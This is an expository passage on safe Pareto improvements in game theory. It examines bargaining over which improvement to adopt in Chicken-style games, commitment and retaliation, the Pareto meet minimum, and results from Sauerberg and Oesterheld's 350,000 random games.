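Chicken with Concede has many SPIs. If the drivers can make payments, they can produce any payoffs totaling up to 8, while the original game gives them a total of 6 unless they crash, so they have 2 to share. The even version below is Sauerberg and Oesterheld's token game. The other two versions, and the calculations that compare them, do not come from the literature.

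| Original outcome | Row's version | Column's version | Even version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare (−9, −9) | −7, −9 | −9, −7 | −2, −2 |
| Row wins (5, 1) | 7, 1 | 5, 3 | 5, 3 |
| Column wins (1, 5) | 3, 5 | 1, 7 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve (3, 3) | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Row's version adds 2 to all of the row driver's payoffs, and Column's version does the same for the column driver. The even version gives the extra 2 to whoever would have lost, or 1 to each driver if both would have swerved. All three are isomorphic to ordinary Chicken and leave nobody worse off.

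The selfish versions prevent few crashes. To produce (−7, −9), for example, the drivers could hold a lottery in which they really crash 11 times out of 12, with the column driver paying the row driver 1. In the even version, they crash only 5 times out of 12.

The parties can know that each SPI is safe without knowing which one they prefer. Row's version is worth 2 to the row driver whatever happens. The even version is worth 7 if the drivers would have crashed, but nothing if the row driver would have won. On average, it is worth more than 2 only if the row driver expects less than 1 from the original game. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that if one SPI mostly improves the conflict outcome and another mostly improves the other outcomes, the parties need probabilities to compare them.

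Suppose each driver can either insist on an SPI that adds 1.5 to its own payoffs and 0.5 to the other's, or accept what the other wants. If both are willing to accept, each gains 1. The table shows each driver's gain over the original game.

| | Insist | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| **Insist** | 0, 0 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| **Accept** | 0.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

This is another game of Chicken, so the drivers face a new equilibrium selection problem. It is less dangerous than the original, because if they fail to agree, they just play the original game. But they could still crash in that game and get −9 each.

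### Announcing a proposal first

If the row driver announces an SPI first and can't withdraw it, the drivers are in effect playing the ultimatum game with 2 to divide. The row driver could offer to add 1.9 to its own payoffs and 0.1 to the column driver's. In theory the column driver should accept, since refusing means giving up 0.1. But if it would refuse more than 47% of the time, the row driver would do better to offer an equal split that the column driver was sure to accept.

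Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument that people might retaliate against an unfair commitment may also apply to lopsided SPIs. A person who rejects a small offer in the ultimatum game gives up a gain. If people treat SPIs the same way, they may refuse a lopsided one even though it leaves them no worse off.

The column driver could also move first by announcing that it will refuse anything less than half. Both drivers then have a reason to announce first, and if their announcements are incompatible, they lose the SPI.

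### When only one party can commit

A party can more easily take advantage if it is the only one that can make detailed commitments. Oesterheld and Conitzer call an SPI unilateral if only one player has to change its representative's instructions. Their example is the Complicated Temptation Game, in which two players each deploy a robot. Each robot can work on Project 1, which Player 1 prefers, or Project 2, which Player 2 prefers. The robots are more effective if they work on the same project.

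The robots also share a resource that Robot 2 manages. Robot 1 can use it as intended or try to steal as much as possible. Robot 2 can give Robot 1 free access or control access tightly, but tight control makes both robots less efficient. Player 1 is better off if its robot steals, whatever Robot 2 does, so Robot 2 controls access. The robots still have to settle on a project. Player 1 gets 4 if both choose Project 1, 2 if both choose Project 2, and 1 if they choose differently.

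Player 1 can improve this by forbidding its robot to steal, because Robot 2 then has no reason to control access. However, Player 1's payoffs from the projects would no longer be a simple rescaling of the old ones, and Player 2 might worry that this would make the robots more likely to choose Project 1. Player 1 therefore also tells its robot to keep valuing the combinations of projects at 4, 2 and 1. Player 2's payoffs all rise by 1, so the new choice between projects is isomorphic to the old one, and both players are at least as well off whatever the robots choose.

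Player 1 could instead commit its robot to never steal and always work on Project 1. If Robot 2 takes this commitment as given and chooses its best response, it gives free access and works on Project 1 too. Player 2 then loses any chance of getting its preferred project.

The risk of retaliation may restrain Player 1, as with Aliceland's commitment to invade. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that even if Player 2 can't set up an SPI, it might be able to commit its robot to retaliate against any commitment that clearly leaves Player 2 worse off, and it might have done so long before.

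A threat to retaliate against losses has a weakness here that Oesterheld and Conitzer do not discuss. Player 2 is worse off only if the robots would otherwise have reached a better outcome for Player 2, such as Project 2, and nobody knows whether they would have. Player 1 can claim that they would have chosen Project 1 anyway. The players don't need to settle this question if they use the SPI.

### Refusing unless the other side pays

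A party can also try to demand payment for its agreement. Suppose the row driver says it is sure to win the original game. If that were true, the even version would be worth nothing to the row driver and 2 to the column driver. The row driver could then ask for a payment of 1 to take part, claiming that it would lose nothing by refusing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that an SPI's value to a player depends on that player's private beliefs, which players may misreport for strategic reasons.

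The column driver can reject a fixed payment because it would make the SPI unsafe for it. If it pays 1 whatever happens, the even version gives it only 4 if it would have won, compared with 5 in the original game. It can make this objection without arguing about who would have won. The drivers can still divide the gain differently, but only by choosing another SPI, not by adding a fixed payment to the even one.

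In some games, one party can't safely pay the other anything. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a version of Chicken without Concede in which Player 1 gets 6 for winning, while Player 2 still gets 5.

| Original outcome | Best token game with payments |
|---|---|
| Both dare (−9, −9) | −6, −9 |
| Player 1 wins (6, 1) | 6, 1 |
| Player 2 wins (1, 5) | 2, 5 |
| Both swerve (3, 3) | 3.6, 3 |

No outcome has a higher total than (6, 1), so both of those payoffs must stay the same. Player 2's payoff of 1 lies between Player 2's best and worst payoffs, so none of Player 2's payoffs can change, and Player 1 receives the whole gain. The same reasoning fixes the column driver's payoffs when the drivers can't rule out Concede.

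Player 2 has no reason of its own to agree to this SPI, so it might hold out for a share. But if Player 1 promised a fixed payment, it would end up with less than 6 in the case where it would have won. Player 1 might still think the payment worthwhile, but only if it is willing to estimate its chance of winning. The players would then be back to the kind of bargaining that SPIs are meant to avoid.

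Surrogate goals have a similar weakness. In the earlier example, Bob's surrogate goal reduces his average loss from 80 to 30 when Alice threatens him, while Alice gains nothing. She could announce that she will keep threatening his business unless he pays her part of the 50 he would save. Bob could pay her by making his agent slightly more willing to give in to surrogate threats than to ordinary ones. This costs him little if Alice only needs a reason to break a tie, but more if she can credibly hold out for a large share.

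### What a proposal reveals

A party that asks for a milder conflict may reveal that it would suffer badly in a real one. Which SPI it chooses from several could reveal more than its willingness to use one, but Chicken with Concede suggests that revealing more would not always hurt the proposer.

Suppose the column driver learns that the row driver prefers the even version to Row's version. The row driver must then expect less than 1 from the original game. Swerving guarantees at least 1, so the row driver probably fears that its own representative will dare and crash. If the column driver's representative learns this, its best response is to swerve, which helps the row driver.

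The result is different if the proposal reveals that a crash would be worse for the row driver than the column driver had thought. A driver who values a crash at −9 should dare if the other driver's chance of daring is below 1/6, or about 17%. If the row driver actually values a crash at −20, that limit falls to about 9%. The column driver then has reason to expect the row driver to swerve, and therefore has reason to dare.

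A proposal may also reveal very little. The row driver might suggest the even version only because it expects the column driver to reject anything more selfish. And if both drivers must submit their proposals at the same time, neither can use the other's to decide how hard to bargain.

### Accepting whatever the other side wants

Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge the selection problem but argue that a party can benefit from SPIs without solving it. It can agree to any SPI the other side demands, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. In games like the Demand Game, every such SPI removes war, so even a very accommodating party gains if war would otherwise have occurred.

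In the extended Demand Game, for example, Bobbesia gains 3 if Aliceland's preferred SPI prevents a war, and 4 if its own does. If Bobbesia insists on its own SPI, it risks losing the 3 to gain 1 more, which is worthwhile only if Aliceland is more than 75% likely to give way.

The argument is much weaker in Chicken with Concede. Row's version doesn't benefit the column driver, even if the drivers would have crashed, and no other token game can safely improve on it. Every outcome except the crash already has the maximum total of 8, so those payoffs must stay the same, and a linear rescaling that leaves them unchanged can't change the crash either. An SPI may therefore leave conflict just as bad for one party, even when no other token game can safely improve on that SPI.

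If both parties are accommodating, they also need a way to decide whose proposal to accept. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a symmetric SPI would be a natural focal point in a symmetric game. That would rule out Row's and Column's versions, but the drivers would still have an alternative to the even version, which is to add 1 to both players' payoffs in every outcome. A driver prefers this alternative if it expects more than 3 from the original game, and the even version otherwise. So a confident driver and a worried one could disagree even if both wanted a symmetric SPI.

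### The Pareto meet minimum

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé propose a partial solution that doesn't require either party to accept whatever the other demands. It is meant to guarantee each party at least the lowest payoff that party gets in any efficient outcome. Together, these lowest payoffs form the Pareto meet minimum.

In the earlier example of two people arranging a meeting, Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, and Slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second. The efficient outcomes are these two slots and lotteries between them, so each person gets at least 1 in all of them. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (1, 1). Meeting in Slot 3 also gives them these payoffs. If they fail to agree on a slot, each gets 0.

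The proposal extends the idea of a renegotiation program. Instead of naming a single replacement for a bad outcome, each program names a set of replacements that it would accept:

1. The programs work out what their default programs would do. If the result is efficient, they keep it.
2. If it isn't, each program lists outcomes that it would accept instead. Each must be at least as good for both players as the default result.
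3. If the lists overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap that nothing else in the overlap improves on. If they don't overlap, the default result stands.

A longer list lets a person accept a modest improvement without giving up the chance of a better one. The first person can list Slot 1 and every outcome that is no better than Slot 1 for either person. If the second person's program also accepts Slot 1, they meet in Slot 1. If the program accepts only outcomes that give the first person no more than 1, they can still meet in Slot 3.

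The players also have to agree on the rule for choosing from the overlap. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé argue that this doesn't create another conflict of interest, because players can adjust their lists to produce the same result under any rule. They compare agreeing on a rule to agreeing on a programming language.

A player's list can depend on how the other program makes its own list. This is necessary because, although adding Slot 3 would prevent a failure against some opponents, with others it might lead the shared rule to choose Slot 3 when the player would otherwise have got something better.

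#### What each player adds to its list

To guarantee the minimum, each player adds a set of outcomes that the paper calls its Pareto meet projection. In these outcomes, the player gets at least its minimum and never less than it would otherwise have got. The other player gets exactly its own minimum or what it would otherwise have got, whichever is more.

If the two people would otherwise have failed to meet, the first person adds every outcome worth exactly 1 to the second person and between 1 and 3 to the first. The second person does the reverse. The additions overlap at (1, 1), so the two are sure to reach an agreement worth at least 1 to each.

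The additions stop there to avoid rewarding harder bargaining. Suppose the first person also offered to toss a coin between Slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each. A second person who would have accepted Slot 1 and got 1 could now remove Slot 1 from their list and get 2 from the coin toss. The first person would get 2 instead of 3. By contrast, nothing in the first person's projection is worth more than 1 to the second person, so it gives them no reason to remove Slot 1.

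The paper's Theorem 3 assumes each player is certain that if the other changes its list in response to these additions, it will do so only by accepting more of the added outcomes. It also assumes that adding outcomes that are at least as good for everyone never leads the shared rule to choose something worse for anyone. Under these assumptions, adding the projection never lowers a player's payoff, and if both players add theirs, each gets at least its minimum. As with ordinary renegotiation, the theorem shows only that players weakly prefer to do this.

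#### A flaw and a possible repair

Lukas Finnveden objects that a guaranteed fallback makes it safer to hold out, and this objection applies to these additions. Suppose the first person's program would normally accept Slot 1 and might also accept Slot 2. If the second person removes Slot 1 from their list to hold out for Slot 2, they risk having no meeting and getting 0.

Once the first person adds the projection, the second person no longer risks anything by holding out. If holding out fails, the two can still meet in Slot 3, which is worth 1 to the second person, the same as Slot 1. But the first person may get 1 instead of 3.

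DiGiovanni's conditional offer would restore the risk, because the first person would add the projection only if the second person's list was at least as accommodating as it would have been otherwise. He thinks this fix is promising but isn't confident that it works.

#### Why the guarantee stops there

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé also prove that players can't count on getting much more than the minimum, even if they renegotiate over many rounds and every round makes both better off. Suppose the first player expects the second to concede a little more in each round and eventually accept an outcome worth almost 3 to the first player. The first player's best plan is then to concede very little. If the second player expects the same of the first, they end up barely above (1, 1), though a coin toss would have given them 2 each. The theorem's assumptions allow these expectations even though they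 are wrong.

How much the Pareto meet minimum guarantees depends on which outcomes are possible. In ordinary Chicken without payments, it is (1, 1), far better than a crash. If the Demand Game had only its armed actions, the minimum would be (0, 0), also better than a war. But in the full Demand Game, an armed Aliceland can get 5 by invading an unarmed Bobbesia, which then gets −5. This outcome is efficient because nothing else gives Aliceland as much. The same is true with the countries reversed, so the minimum is (−5, −5). That is worse than the −3 each country gets from a war, so the guarantee is worthless.

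Unlimited payments cause the same problem. In Chicken with Concede, one driver could end up with 100 and the other with −92, and this would be efficient because the total is 8. There is then no lowest efficient payoff to guarantee as a minimum. The parties would first have to agree to exclude such extreme outcomes, and they might disagree about which ones to exclude.

### How often do parties want different improvements?

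Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often the selection problem arises in their 350,000 random games. They generated 50,000 games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions, drawing every payoff at random between 0 and 1. They treated the choice of an SPI as a bargaining problem in which the players play the original game if they fail to agree. They valued an SPI by a player's average gain over the outcomes left after removing strictly dominated actions, treating those outcomes as equally likely.

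They compared three main ways of creating an SPI: agreeing on a single fixed result, playing a token game, and giving representatives altered payoffs, as in the Demand Game. The table shows the percentage of all games in each category.

| Type of SPI | An SPI exists | Only one player can gain | Both can gain and want the same SPI | Both can gain but want different SPIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed result | 7.5% | 0% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
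| Fixed result with payments | 10.1% | 0% | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| Altered payoffs | 6.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| Altered payoffs with payments | 12.1% | 0% | 4.7% | 7.4% |

Altered payoffs produced the fewest SPIs but also the least conflict. When both players could gain, they wanted different SPIs in 3% of games with altered payoffs and 39% of token games. Adding payments raised these figures to 61% and 63%. Sauerberg and Oesterheld explain that payments let players transfer gains to each other, which gives them more to disagree about.

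For the games with a real conflict, they also measured what share of its largest possible gain a player received under the other player's favourite SPI and under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains.

| Type of SPI | Other player's favourite | Nash bargaining solution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed result | 14% | 67% |
| Fixed result with payments | 10% | 55% |
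| Token game | 15% | 68% |
| Token game with payments | 9% | 62% |
| Altered payoffs | 46% | 82% |
| Altered payoffs with payments | 7% | 54% |

The middle column roughly shows how well a player would do by accepting whatever the other side wanted. With altered payoffs, the player would get nearly half of its largest possible gain on average. If the representatives could also treat copies of the same action as different actions, it would get 75%. With payments, it would get less than a tenth. Oesterheld and Conitzer's advice to be accommodating therefore looks much better for the kind of SPI they had in mind than for token games with payments. A compromise does far better in every case, but the players have to agree on one.

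These figures probably understate the difficulty of real negotiations. The players in the experiment know what each SPI is worth to both of them, while real parties may disagree about this and have reasons to hide what they believe. Random payoffs also don't reflect the directly opposed interests of two countries that want the same desert.

The games in which only one player can gain don't count as conflicts in the table either. But in those games the other player has no reason to agree and may hold out for a payment that nobody can safely make. If we include them, the players have something to argue about in 89% of the games where a token game with payments is an SPI.
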